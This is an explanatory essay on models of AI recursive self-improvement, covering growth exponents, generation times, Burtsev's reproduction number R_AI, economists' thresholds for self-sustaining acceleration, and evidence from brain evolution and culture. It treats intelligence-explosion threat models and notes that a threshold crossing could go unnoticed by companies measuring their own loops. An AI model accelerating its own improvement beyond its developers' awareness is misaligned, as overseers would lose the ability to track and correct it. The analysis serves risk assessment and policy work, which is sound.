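At r = 0.99 growth keeps slowing forever, while at r = 1.01 efficiency eventually reaches infinity. Yet both cases take about five years to produce the first thousandfold gain, and their times differ by less than four months. A hundred doublings, which would multiply efficiency by about 10^30, would take 36 years at r = 1.01 and 72 at r = 0.99, but software would surely reach some physical limit long before a gain that large. Crossing r = 1 therefore makes little observable difference unless r ends up well above 1.

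At r = 1.2 the difference matters. The first thousandfold gain takes about three years, and the equation predicts infinite efficiency less than a year and a half later. At r = 0.8, progress slows noticeably after the first few doublings, but the AI still becomes a thousand times as efficient in about twelve years. The range of r to aim for is wide if both of these count as gradual, but narrow if only steady doubling does.

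Yudkowsky's second argument was about speed. In reply to readers, he said that an AI's progress would be either so slow that it looked stuck or so fast that it looked like an explosion, because the speeds people find comfortable are a small part of the possible range. He compared them to livable temperatures, which are rare in a universe mostly far hotter or colder than Earth. This is a claim about c rather than p. If the first doubling took six hours instead of six months, all the times in the table would be about 730 times shorter, and ten doublings at r = 1 would take two and a half days.

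One reader replied that people would do the work of improving AI until it was very capable, and that AI would still rely on them for some time after that, for instance to build its parts. This is a good reply about the start of the process. The first doubling after AI takes over should take about as long as the last one before it, unless the handover is sudden. After that, p determines how quickly the pace diverges from the human pace.

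The same reader asked how Yudkowsky could rule out a takeoff of six months if, as he admitted, nobody could calculate its course. Yudkowsky replied that one can estimate the size of a target without predicting the path of what might hit it, as with the small region of space that the asteroid Apophis would have to pass through to strike the Earth. But you can infer the chance of a hit from the target's size only if you have some idea where the path begins, and a process that starts at human speed is already inside the target.

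### Returns that diminish

Exponential growth need not be explosive either. In a series of posts for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy in January 2018, the computer scientist Edward Felten observed that a savings account paying 1 per cent interest grows exponentially without making anyone suddenly rich. Computing power had grown by about 60 per cent a year for decades, a roughly ten-billion-fold improvement, but its effects on society had been gradual.

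Felten thought self-improvement might be much slower than exponential, and used computer chess as his example. From the 1980s onwards, computing power and the efficiency of the algorithms grew exponentially, but the playing strength of chess programs rose in a nearly straight line. He measured strength in Elo ratings, under which a player 100 points ahead should win 64 per cent of the time. If designing machines is like playing chess, he reasoned, exponential growth in intelligence would improve designs only at a steady rate. The rate of improvement would then be proportional to log(A), and A would grow as t·log(t), which is only slightly faster than linear.

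In this model, an AI that goes from A = 1,000 to A = 1,000,000 only doubles its rate of improvement. If its first doubling took six months, the thousandfold gain would take nearly 290 years. The time depends on where A starts, but for any starting point above 10 it is far longer than the five years that exponential growth would take.

Felten found it "very plausible" that machine design has diminishing returns, but he did not claim to know this. He called it a question for computational complexity theory, which studies how much more a computer can achieve with more resources. His argument does not show that AI research resembles chess, but it is enough to refute Good's word "unquestionably", because it describes a machine that can design better machines without causing an explosion.

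The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a more general model in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In it, intelligence grows at a rate equal to "optimization power" (the effort going into improvement) divided by "recalcitrance" (the system's resistance to improvement). In the simplest case, outsiders contribute a fixed effort, the AI adds effort in proportion to its own intelligence, and recalcitrance stays constant, so intelligence grows exponentially.

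Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, replied that recalcitrance might rise as the AI becomes more intelligent, because the AI will make the easy improvements first. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, it cancels the extra effort, and intelligence grows linearly.

If effort is proportional to A and recalcitrance to A^q, then p = 1 − q. Bostrom's simple case, with constant recalcitrance, gives p = 1, and Benthall's, where recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, gives p = 0. If recalcitrance rises with the square root of intelligence, p is ½ and growth is quadratic. Recalcitrance could also fall for a while if better AIs found better methods, and p would then be above 1. We therefore can't predict much about growth from the fact that improvements get harder to find unless we also know how much harder they get.

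To analyse recalcitrance further, Benthall considered one skill that any highly intelligent system would need, prediction. He modelled it as Bayesian inference, in which the system gives each hypothesis a probability before it sees any evidence, called the prior, and updates these probabilities as data arrive. Such a system could improve by calculating its updates more accurately or more quickly, by starting from a better prior, or by getting better data. Once the updates are exact, they can't become more accurate, and the hardware limits how quickly they can be calculated. The system can't deliberately improve its prior, since by definition the prior contains whatever it did not learn from data. That leaves getting better data, which the system can do only by interacting with the outside world.

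The limits on accuracy and speed would prevent an explosion only if AI were already close to them, and Benthall gives no estimate of how close it is. The point about data is stronger, since better thinking cannot replace the results of experiments that nobody has run. Benthall acknowledged that his argument was "not decisive", and his model is too general to justify his conclusion that people worried about AI should focus on other matters, such as who controls data.

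### Faster than exponential but never infinite

Felten argued that the growth rate could not become infinite, and concluded that growth could not be faster than exponential. The equation dA/dt = c·A^p encourages this inference because any solution that grows faster than an exponential reaches infinity in finite time. Ord shows that this link comes from using powers of A and does not hold for all growth equations.

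He replaces A^p with any function f(A) that stays positive. A small gain in capability, dA, takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times for every gain between today's level and infinity gives the date of the singularity, if there is one:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A).

If the total is finite, growth is singular, meaning that A becomes infinite at a definite date. Otherwise, A eventually passes every level but remains finite at any given date.

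The simplest example of growth between exponential and singular is dA/dt = A·log(A). Here log(A) grows exponentially, so A squares itself at regular intervals, going for example from 10 to 100, then to 10,000 and then to 100 million. A soon outgrows any exponential but is finite at every date. Ord suggests this could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each becomes slightly more productive as their numbers grow, in proportion to log(A), because they benefit from each other's findings. Multiplying the number of researchers by the productivity of each gives A·log(A).

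Few functions lie in this region. Squaring the logarithm, or replacing it with even a tiny extra power of A, makes growth singular again. Ord says he would consider the possibility little more than an interesting footnote if it depended on these continuous equations alone. It becomes much more important once the model includes the time each improvement takes.

### The time round the loop

An AI has to design a new training method, test it and train a successor before the successor can do any research. Ord calls this delay the loop's generation time, borrowing the term from epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. A differential equation leaves out this delay, because in it every improvement starts helping with the next one immediately.

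Generation times in AI development vary widely. In Ord's examples, replacing the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades, developing a better method of training a large model takes months, and rewriting a scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and instructions) takes seconds. The quickest loops change only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. An AI that repeatedly rewrites its own scaffold may improve, but Ord expects it to run out of useful changes quickly if the model itself stays the same.

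If the generation time never falls below some positive minimum, singular growth (reaching infinity in finite time) is impossible, however large the gains. Only a limited number of generations can occur before any given date, and each adds a finite amount.

Growth can be far slower when an AI benefits from its improvements only at the end of each generation than when it benefits continuously. Take p = 2 and an AI that starts at A = 1, with time measured in generations. Under the continuous equation, dA/dt = A², A becomes infinite after exactly one generation. If the AI instead has to finish each generation before it benefits, A increases by A² at the end of each one. A is then only 2 after the first generation, followed by 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. This is still far faster than exponential growth. With six-month generations, A would pass three million in two and a half years.

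Singular growth requires the generations to get shorter. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. Suppose that computing speeds double every two years and that AIs take over the research behind this. Once their computers are twice as fast, they need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. These times add up to four years, so in the model infinitely many doublings happen within four years. In practice, each doubling of chip performance has taken more labour and capital than the last, and chip factories can't produce new generations of hardware arbitrarily quickly.

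Ord's theorem gives the exact requirement. Growth is singular if and only if two conditions both hold:

- The sum of all the generation times is finite.
- The sum of all the gains in A is infinite.

Doing better on one condition can't make up for failing the other. Ord illustrates this with two loops. In the first, the nth generation takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. The generation times shrink towards zero, but their sum, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, is infinite, so growth is not singular. In the second, the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. The total time is finite and the gains still add up to infinity, so growth is singular.

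The first loop would be far more alarming to live through, even though mathematicians would classify it as the milder one. If A starts at 1 in the first loop, it grows to a number with more than 600 digits in just over two years. In the second, A has gained only about 14 after thirteen and a half years and a million generations, and the singularity is another 87 years away.

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to approach zero. He considers this course plausible if each generation multiplies A by a constant factor. At first, people do all the research and A grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over the research, generations get shorter, so growth is faster than exponential for a time. Once generations are as short as they can be, growth is exponential again, but at machine speed. Finally, A levels off as it approaches some limit.

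Much therefore depends on the minimum generation time. If an AI loop can't continue without a three-month training run, that limits its speed, much as delayed neutrons slowed the reaction in the Chicago pile, though each run could still produce very large gains. For this reason, Ord suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the two main stages of training.

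Doubling times are easier to measure but can be misleading, because they combine the gain per generation with the generation time. A loop that doubles A every second has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it every two seconds. If the gain per generation keeps increasing while the generation time stays fixed, the doubling time can shrink towards zero, but A will still not become infinite in a finite time.

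Avoiding a singularity would not make self-improvement safe. Ord gives the example of AI that makes research ten times as fast without changing the shape of its progress. This would not be an explosion by any definition, but each year would bring a decade's worth of advances.

### Why a few years of data cannot settle it

Ord points out that if capability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next, 30 per cent the month after and so on, A would grow only as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. That is faster than exponential but finite at every date, though an observer who saw the first three months might conclude that capability was heading for a singularity.

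Even perfect data would not solve this problem, because whether growth is singular depends on f(A) all the way to infinity, and measurements cover only the levels AI has already reached. Two AIs could both follow dA/dt = A² until they are a million times as capable as they are now, after which one continues as before and the other improves only in proportion to A. Their records would be identical up to that point, but only the first would reach infinity in finite time.

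Estimates of r have the same limitation. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that feedback could overcome diminishing returns, but the kind of evidence it uses comes from past research and may not hold for much better AIs. Ord still counts returns above 1 as evidence for an explosion and returns below 1 as evidence against one. He would also look at whether returns are rising or falling, and how far and how fast generation times can shrink.

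He adds that the models are extremely sensitive near their borderlines, but measurements of AI are rough. The table above shows that this matters less in the near term. Nobody could tell r = 0.99 from r = 1.01 with real data, but the two give nearly the same time for the first thousandfold gain. Confusing 0.8 with 1.2 would be much more serious, because that gain takes about twelve years at 0.8 and about three at 1.2.

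### The choice of scale

All of these results also depend on how one measures A, as Felten's chess example shows. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), he reported that some readers had objected to his straight line, arguing that steady gains in Elo are really exponential gains in quality.

The readers had a point, because an Elo rating is logarithmic and, as Ord explains, the underlying quantity is the odds of winning. Each additional 100 points multiplies those odds by about 1.8, so a lead of 100 points gives odds of about 1.8 to 1, a lead of 200 points about 3.2 to 1, and a lead of 300 points about 5.6 to 1. The record of computer chess is therefore linear in Elo and exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Exponential inputs have brought diminishing returns when measured in Elo, but exponential outputs when measured in odds.

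Elo points and odds of winning at chess are both valid scales, but choosing between them is not enough to support Felten's conclusion. Feedback depends on how much faster a better machine would design the next one, which neither scale measures. The efficiency model avoids this problem because doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the same computers can run. There is no agreed unit for improvements that make AIs cleverer rather than more numerous.

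Singular growth is less sensitive than exponential growth to the choice of scale. If A grows at a rate of A·log(A), then A grows faster than exponentially, log(A) grows exponentially, and the logarithm of log(A) grows linearly, so the same progress can be described in any of these three ways. But if A becomes infinite on a certain date, log(A) becomes infinite on the same date, so the singularity appears on both scales.

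The agreement fails when one scale has a maximum and the other does not. Ord gives the example of a machine's average time between failures. If the machine becomes perfectly reliable on a certain date, the time between its failures becomes infinite, but the percentage of tasks it gets right only reaches 100. He raises a similar concern about the time horizon, a widely used measure from the AI evaluation organisation METR. It is the length of the tasks an AI can complete with a given chance of success, based on how long a person would need for them. An infinite time horizon would mean that the AI never failed at the kinds of computer work in METR's tests, however long the task, but it might still learn slowly or lack the creativity to do original research.

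## Models that give AI research a multiplication factor

The growth exponent p describes the whole feedback loop with one number, which simplifies the mathematics but is hard to measure. Two papers from 2026 break the loop into parts that an AI company could in principle measure separately, and each combines those parts into a quantity that works like k in a fission pile. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, calls his version the recursive reproduction number, R_AI. In epidemiology, the reproduction number is the average number of people that one patient infects.

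### How Burtsev builds R_AI

Burtsev measures an AI's capability, x, by what research costs. He imagines a fixed list of research tasks and compares the lowest cost of completing them now with the lowest cost at some starting date. Because x is a logarithm, cutting the cost by 1 per cent adds about 0.01 to x.

Suppose that an AI turns out slightly more capable than its developers expected. It should speed up their later research, but it has also used up some of the improvements within reach, so the next one will be harder to find. Burtsev describes this balance with three quantities:

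- a, the recursive gain, is how much a rise in capability could raise the productivity of later research.
- χ (chi) is the share of that gain that survives into the next system.
- σ (sigma) is the rate at which further progress gets harder as capability rises.

The reproduction number is the surviving gain divided by the added difficulty:

R_AI = χa/σ.

For example, suppose the AI does research tasks for 1 per cent less than expected. If a is 3, this could make research 3 per cent more productive. But if half of that benefit is lost because the AI's work fails in testing or waits for review, χ is 0.5 and research becomes only 1.5 per cent more productive. If σ is 2, the next improvement is 2 per cent harder to make, so R_AI is 1.5/2, or 0.75, and the AI's lead over expectations shrinks. If the company speeds up its reviews and raises χ to 0.8, research becomes 2.4 per cent more productive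 and R_AI is 1.2. The lead then grows and gives later research a larger boost.

These quantities describe the research process, not the AI's level of intelligence. χ can be high in a laboratory whose staff check the AI's work quickly, and low in a fully automated one whose results keep failing. The same AI could therefore be subcritical at one company and supercritical at another. Burtsev places the threshold in the whole research process, including the people, whereas Good and von Neumann placed it in the machine itself.

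His equation for the lead, ξ, is

dξ/dt = −vσ·ξ(t) + vχa·ξ(t − τ),

where v is the current speed of progress and τ is the time an improvement takes to return as better research. The negative term is the added difficulty, and the positive term is the feedback from one cycle earlier. Since v multiplies both, hiring more researchers or buying more computers speeds up the whole process without changing whether R_AI is above 1. The exception is spending that also changes χ or a, for instance by clearing a queue of experiments.

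### Why a crossing could go unnoticed

If investment is steady and the delay is negligible, the balance between χa and σ also determines whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. Progress stops slowing and starts to speed up at R_AI = 1. Its speed is not changing at that point, so a graph of x looks almost straight for some distance on either side.

With the delay included, the lead grows near the threshold at a rate of about

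vσ(R_AI − 1)/(1 + vσR_AI·τ).

This rate is slightly negative just below R_AI = 1 and slightly positive just above it, with no jump in between.

Burtsev also calculates how quickly a lead can grow if research becomes very fast but the development cycle, τ, does not get shorter. The growth rate then approaches ln(R_AI)/τ. With R_AI at 1.1 and a half-year cycle, this is 0.0953/0.5, or about 0.19 a year. Each cycle multiplies the lead by 1.1, so the lead doubles in just over seven cycles, or about 3.6 years. Doubling would take 35 years at an R_AI of 1.01 and six months at 2.

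Slower research makes the crossing even harder to detect. At the starting pace in Burtsev's scenarios, progress gets only about 8 per cent harder each year. A lead with an R_AI of 1.1 would then take about 87 years to double if nothing else changed.

Growth has limits other than the delay τ, which Ord calls the generation time, and they may matter sooner. Burtsev points out that researchers can divide work among themselves only up to a point, and Epoch AI, a research institute, has published an argument that this limit could delay a singularity even after AI has taken over research.

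Fast progress does not prove that R_AI has passed 1 either. A company that triples its staff and computing power will probably improve its AI faster whether R_AI is 0.2 or 2, and its benchmark scores alone are not enough to tell which. Burtsev concludes that telling the two apart would require estimating the gain and the added difficulty over several development cycles.

### From no feedback to strong feedback

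Burtsev illustrates different values of R_AI by simulating progress on a scale from 0 (today's capability) to 1 (the limit of current methods). He places artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across a chosen set of tasks, at 0.5 and artificial superintelligence (ASI) at 0.8. In every scenario, the cycle takes six months, χ rises smoothly from 0.5 towards 1, and σ equals 2/(1 − x). Only the value of a differs. The R_AI values in the table are calculated from his formula.

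| Feedback | a | R_AI at the start | Highest R_AI | Years to AGI | Years to ASI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 |
| Subcritical | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| Weakly supercritical | 3 | 0.75 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| Temporary takeoff | 6 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| Strong | 15 | 3.75 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.95 |

Even feedback far below the threshold makes ASI arrive 22 years earlier. Strong feedback cuts the time between AGI and ASI from 72 years to less than six months.

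R_AI crosses 1 only in the weakly supercritical scenario, where it rises above 1 when x is about 0.11 and falls back below it at about 0.30, well before AGI. In the two faster scenarios, R_AI is above 1 from the start, so they show what would follow if AI research were already supercritical in 2026.

The model's dates don't shift sharply when the peak of R_AI crosses 1. If a is 2.7 instead of 3, R_AI peaks at 0.95. A rough calculation that ignores the half-year delay then puts AGI less than a year later than with a = 3, and ASI about three years later. In this model, it is much more useful to know how high R_AI goes and for how long than whether it passes 1.

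In all the scenarios with feedback, R_AI eventually falls towards zero because the difficulty σ grows without limit as x approaches 1, while a stays fixed and χ cannot exceed 1. The difficulty is 2 at the start, 4 at AGI and 10 at ASI. Even with strong feedback, R_AI is down to 1.5 at ASI and drops below 1 at about x = 0.87. The AI keeps what it has gained, but further progress slows.

This ending follows from the assumption that current methods have a fixed limit. Burtsev notes that a new architecture or training method could raise the limit, which would immediately increase R_AI and might start another burst. He says the result describes one research paradigm, not a final ceiling on AI.

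Hardware could also delay the later stages. In one example, ASI needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI, and the available computing power grows by about 28 per cent a year. If eight times the computing power that AGI needs is available when the software is ready, hardware never delays the weakly supercritical scenario. If only twice as much is available, ASI comes later, even though R_AI at each level of capability is the same.

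The dates deserve little weight. Burtsev writes that the values behind a, χ and the increasing difficulty of progress are "not presently constrained by direct empirical estimates", and that he chose them to show different kinds of behaviour. His baseline of 24 years to AGI, which assumes no feedback, comes from surveys in which experts' median dates were around 2050. Those experts presumably expected AI to help with some of the research, so the model probably counts that help twice.

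### Subcritical laboratories in a supercritical field

A group of laboratories can be supercritical together even if each is subcritical alone. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own improvements, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements through published papers, shared software and staff who change jobs. If both make the same small improvement, each laboratory's next improvement will be 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 times as large. Two subcritical lumps of uranium can likewise become supercritical when they are close enough for neutrons to pass between them.

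For larger groups, Burtsev puts these numbers in a matrix and calculates its spectral radius, which here gives the long-run factor by which leads multiply each round. He proves that, ignoring delays, leads grow across the whole field when this factor is above 1.

He compares three imaginary research fields, again with invented values. In the closed field, the leading laboratory is exactly critical and shares little with two subcritical rivals. In the open field, three subcritical laboratories share a lot. The third field consists of rival blocs that invest more in research but take longer to learn from each other.

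| Research field | Research effort | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to ASI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Open field | 0.8 | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Rival blocs | 1.2 | 9.0 | 4.4 |

The rival blocs reach AGI first, but the open field goes from AGI to ASI fastest despite making the least effort. If real laboratories interact this way, every company could correctly report that its own loop was subcritical even though AI research as a whole was not.

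### The economists' condition

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper by nine economists, uses the theory of economic growth to derive nearly the same threshold. The economists ask when AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of researchers and a fixed supply of computers, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. Algorithmic efficiency is higher when training an AI to a given level takes less computing power. Self-sustaining acceleration requires the growth rate of this efficiency to rise as efficiency rises.

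Suppose that efficiency rises by 1 per cent. The new ideas may make further ideas easier or harder to find, which changes the rate of improvement by s per cent. The AI also becomes more capable and does more research, which raises the rate by another f per cent. The growth rate is the rate of improvement divided by the level of efficiency, so it rises only if improvements speed up by more than 1 per cent:

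s + f > 1.

Economists call s and f elasticities. Their sum is the growth exponent p from the previous section. Cunningham and colleagues call growth with p below 1 "fizzling out".

If x in Burtsev's model is the logarithm of efficiency, the two conditions are the same. His χa is f, and his σ is 1 − s, so

R_AI = f/(1 − s).

This is above 1 exactly when s + f is above 1. With s = 0.2 and f = 0.5, for example, p is 0.7 and R_AI is about 0.63, and both would reach 1 if f rose to 0.8. The main difference between the papers is how they use this condition. Burtsev includes the delay, so he can calculate how fast a lead would grow, while Cunningham and colleagues relate the parts to published data and try to estimate whether AI has crossed the threshold.

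### A rough calculation

Cunningham and colleagues rewrite R_AI as a product of three factors: the returns to research (r), the extra research effort that comes from more capable AI, and the extra capability that comes from greater efficiency. In the simple model of fully automated research, the last two factors multiply to 1, which leaves the familiar condition r > 1.

They put r at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency roughly tripled each year while research staff and the computing power for experiments did too. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts results from many benchmarks on a single scale. They estimate from the relationship between ECI scores and training compute that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points, which makes the third factor 6.5. Research effort must therefore rise by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent, for each extra point.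 One point is the difference between Anthropic's models Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

The actual increase seems to be smaller. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made software engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers later estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, which corresponds to an R_AI of about 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues therefore conclude that feedback is "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, though it appears to be strengthening.

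They think the fourfold figure is probably too high. It comes from the engineers' own impressions, and making engineers four times as productive does not quadruple research effort, which also depends on experiments. Both problems suggest that AI is further below the threshold than the 9 per cent figure implies.

Other choices could reverse the result. Cunningham and colleagues list an estimate, covering every stage of development, that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. With that figure and the same growth in research inputs, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7 per cent. Another estimate, 2.5-fold a year for the main stage of training large models, would raise the threshold to about 18 per cent.

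Averaging over 16 points could also hide a recent crossing of the threshold. Suppose AI doubled productivity over the first 12 points and doubled it again over the last four. The average increase would still be 9 per cent a point, but the recent increase would be about 19 per cent a point, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the true figure to have risen over time, and point out that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

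Their paper also describes a way to estimate the research gain from spending, which gives a more cautious answer. The gain per ECI point equals the share of the research budget spent on running AI, multiplied by a number they put at 0.15 to 0.3. Even at 0.3, running AI would have to take about half of all research spending to reach the 15 per cent threshold. At 0.15, spending the entire budget on it would fall just short. But the range relies on work from 2023, and they found no data on the share spent on running AI.

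All three factors are so uncertain that the result is more useful for deciding what to measure than for judging where AI stands. In a note on an earlier version, published by METR (2026), two of the economists called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites the same research but adds that gains from newer systems are "likely approaching that threshold". That is plausible given the trend in reported productivity, but nobody has measured how the gain per point has changed from one model to the next.

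### Do feedback loops add up?

The rough calculation leaves out the money that AI earns, which can pay for more computers and data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* adds this economic feedback to the research loop, so the loops can cross the threshold together even if none would alone. The mathematics, which closely resembles Burtsev's treatment of several laboratories, comes from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026). In one of that paper's simulations, growth reached a singularity within six years with software research fully automated but other sectors only 5 per cent automated.

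Bottlenecks weaken the feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues consider an AI whose training involves two processes, only one of which AI can improve. If both initially use the same amount of computing power, eliminating the computing needed for one only halves the total. The loop could be supercritical at first, then stall once the other process accounted for most of the computing, a pattern they call a "growth spurt". Progress could also be narrow, with AI getting rapidly better at optimising algorithms but not at other useful work.

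In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) separates efficiency, or how much work AI does per unit of computing power, from capability, or the share of research tasks it can do at all. He argues that a single multiplication factor hides this difference. In standard models, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one, which implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

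An explosion requires the returns on efficiency and the returns on capability to each exceed 1. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster, but the tasks left to people limit overall progress. Capability gains let AI take on more tasks, but without efficiency gains the same computers have to do them all and soon become the limit.

Tadepalli's main estimates of the returns are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with 95 per cent ranges of 0.60 to 8.22 and 0.45 to 2.52. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of simulations that drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges, but Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency had the lower return in 80 per cent of the simulations, which is a more robust result.

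These results don't necessarily contradict the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues. They estimate how strong the feedback has been since early 2025, while Tadepalli asks whether it could sustain an explosion in the long run. Feedback could be too weak today but become strong enough as AI takes over more tasks, or it could pass the threshold for a time and then run into a bottleneck.

### What follows for the dispute over takeoff

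Yudkowsky can cite Burtsev's model as a precise version of his claim that a self-improving process can change its long-run behaviour without any visible break. But the model also supports Christiano's expectation that AI will speed up research substantially before R_AI reaches 1, and it gives no reason to expect a sudden jump at that point.

The economists' condition strengthens Christiano's point. Suppose people and computers would raise efficiency at a steady percentage rate without help from AI. If R_AI were 0.56, the formula for a subcritical pile implies that efficiency would eventually grow about 2.3 times as fast with AI's help, even though the loop would still be well below the threshold.

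Such a speed-up gives warning only if R_AI rises slowly, because growth lags behind each increase. Neither paper estimates how fast R_AI is rising. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, the research gain would have to rise from about 9 to 15 per cent per ECI point to reach the threshold. For a lead to double in each of Burtsev's half-year cycles, R_AI would have to be at least 2, which would require a gain of about 31 per cent per ECI point. Yudkowsky and Christiano's disagreement over five days or five years is largely about how long AI research would take to achieve that increase.

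## Evidence from human evolution, economic growth and past technologies

Nobody has yet observed an AI improving itself with k above 1, so both sides have looked for evidence in the evolution of the human brain, the growth of the world economy and the history of technology.

### What the growth of the human brain suggests

The main evidence that *If Anyone Builds It* offers for a threshold in intelligence is a comparison between humans and chimpanzees. A human brain has the same main parts as a chimpanzee's but is three or four times as large. Our ancestors' brains reached that size by small steps over a few million years, yet humans have been to the Moon and chimpanzees make only simple tools.

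AI models have already grown by a much larger factor than the one separating chimpanzee and human brain sizes. GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and *If Anyone Builds It* cites an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. That 1,200-fold increase took four years and is equivalent to applying the chimpanzee-to-human factor five or six times in succession. The models improved a great deal, but none began improving itself without people. Either brain size alone was not what mattered in human evolution, or parameter count is a poor counterpart to brain volume.

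In 2013, Yudkowsky argued that brain size explains only a small part of the difference between humans and *Australopithecus*, an early ape-like relative. Selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if a larger brain had been enough to turn *Australopithecus* into a human, evolution would have done it much sooner. He attributed most of the difference to better algorithms, meaning better ways of processing information in the brain.

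Yudkowsky argued that better algorithms also made larger brains more worthwhile. The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same work on 19 per cent, and further thinking brought little benefit, selection would shrink the brain and the energy saved would go elsewhere, for instance to the immune system. Hominid brains grew instead, so the benefits of extra thinking must have continued to justify the energy it used. He suggested that AI might have a similar feedback between hardware and software, in which case extra computing power could push k above 1, as extra bricks did in Chicago. He saw almost no way to estimate how likely this was.

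His other evidence is timing. By his rough dates, about 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from modern humans. If each gain in intelligence had needed ten times as much selection as the last, the second interval should have been far longer than the first. He admitted that named fossils are arbitrary markers, so he also pointed to the graph of brain size against time, which is roughly straight or curves slightly upwards.

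However, time is only a rough measure of the amount of selection. Selection on hominid brains probably intensified once hominids competed mainly through cleverness, so the later interval may have contained much more of it. Yudkowsky replied with a result from population genetics. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through a population of N individuals, and takes about 2·ln(N)/s generations to do so. With s = 0.03 and N = 500,000, the chance is 6 per cent and the time is 875 generations. With s = 0.003, the chance falls to 0.6 per cent and the time rises to 8,750 generations, or more than 200,000 years. If the benefit of each mutation had fallen much, brain evolution would have nearly stopped.

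This sets a lower limit on how much each mutation helped its carriers to reproduce, not on how much it increased their intelligence. Yudkowsky acknowledged that tiny gains in intelligence could have brought large gains in fitness if everyone wanted to mate with whoever seemed even slightly smartest.

The evolutionary record might also mislead us because we could only observe it from a planet where intelligence evolved. Yudkowsky drew on work by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom to argue that this matters little for the last few million years. If many burglars each have five hours to open five locks that usually take ten hours or more apiece, the few who succeed will have spent about an hour on each lock on average, even if some locks are far harder than others. Very improbable steps in evolution should likewise be spread across Earth's history, so the short interval from *Australopithecus* to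 humans is unlikely to contain one.

None of these hominids redesigned their own brains, which improved under steady outside pressure from natural selection. To extend the evidence to self-improvement, Yudkowsky asked what would happen if a mind's own ability drove the improvement instead. Since selection seemed to have produced linear or "moderately superlinear" gains, he expected such a mind either to get stuck early or to improve explosively.

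Linear gains are not enough for an explosion, because they correspond to returns of r = 1 in the growth equations, which give only exponential growth. An explosion needs superlinear gains, which Yudkowsky himself said could come entirely from intensifying selection. There is also no agreed way to convert brain volume into research ability. The fossils are therefore better evidence against an intelligence fizzle, in which returns collapse, than for an explosion.

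### Culture and the target of selection

People with essentially modern brains lived for more than a hundred thousand years before anyone farmed. The difference between a hunter-gatherer and an astronaut is mostly knowledge that people accumulated and passed on. Better individual brains may therefore explain much less of the difference between humans and chimpanzees than they first appear to.

The spread of culture also has a threshold. Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020) cites simulations by the biologists Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland in which culture becomes far more useful as copying gets more accurate. If each learner has a 90 per cent chance of copying a skill correctly and then teaches one other person, the skill passes through an average of 1/(1 − 0.9), or ten, people before it is lost. At 95 per cent, it passes through twenty. This is the formula for a subcritical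 pile, with copying accuracy in place of k. If each person teaches two others, the skill can spread indefinitely once accuracy exceeds 50 per cent.

A species could cross this threshold through a small improvement in memory or attention. But a reader of Ngo's post objected that some skills are easier to copy than others. For example, catching a fish is easier to copy than building a house. Each skill might therefore cross the threshold abruptly while the number of skills in a culture rose gradually.

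If culture caused most of the jump in human progress, AI may not be able to repeat it. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that human progress accelerated because culture removed a handicap specific to evolution. Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, because genes do not record it. AI developers have never faced that restriction, and they train their models on humanity's accumulated writing from the start. *If Anyone Builds It* similarly concedes that language and science may not act as thresholds for AI, which had some knowledge of both from the outset.

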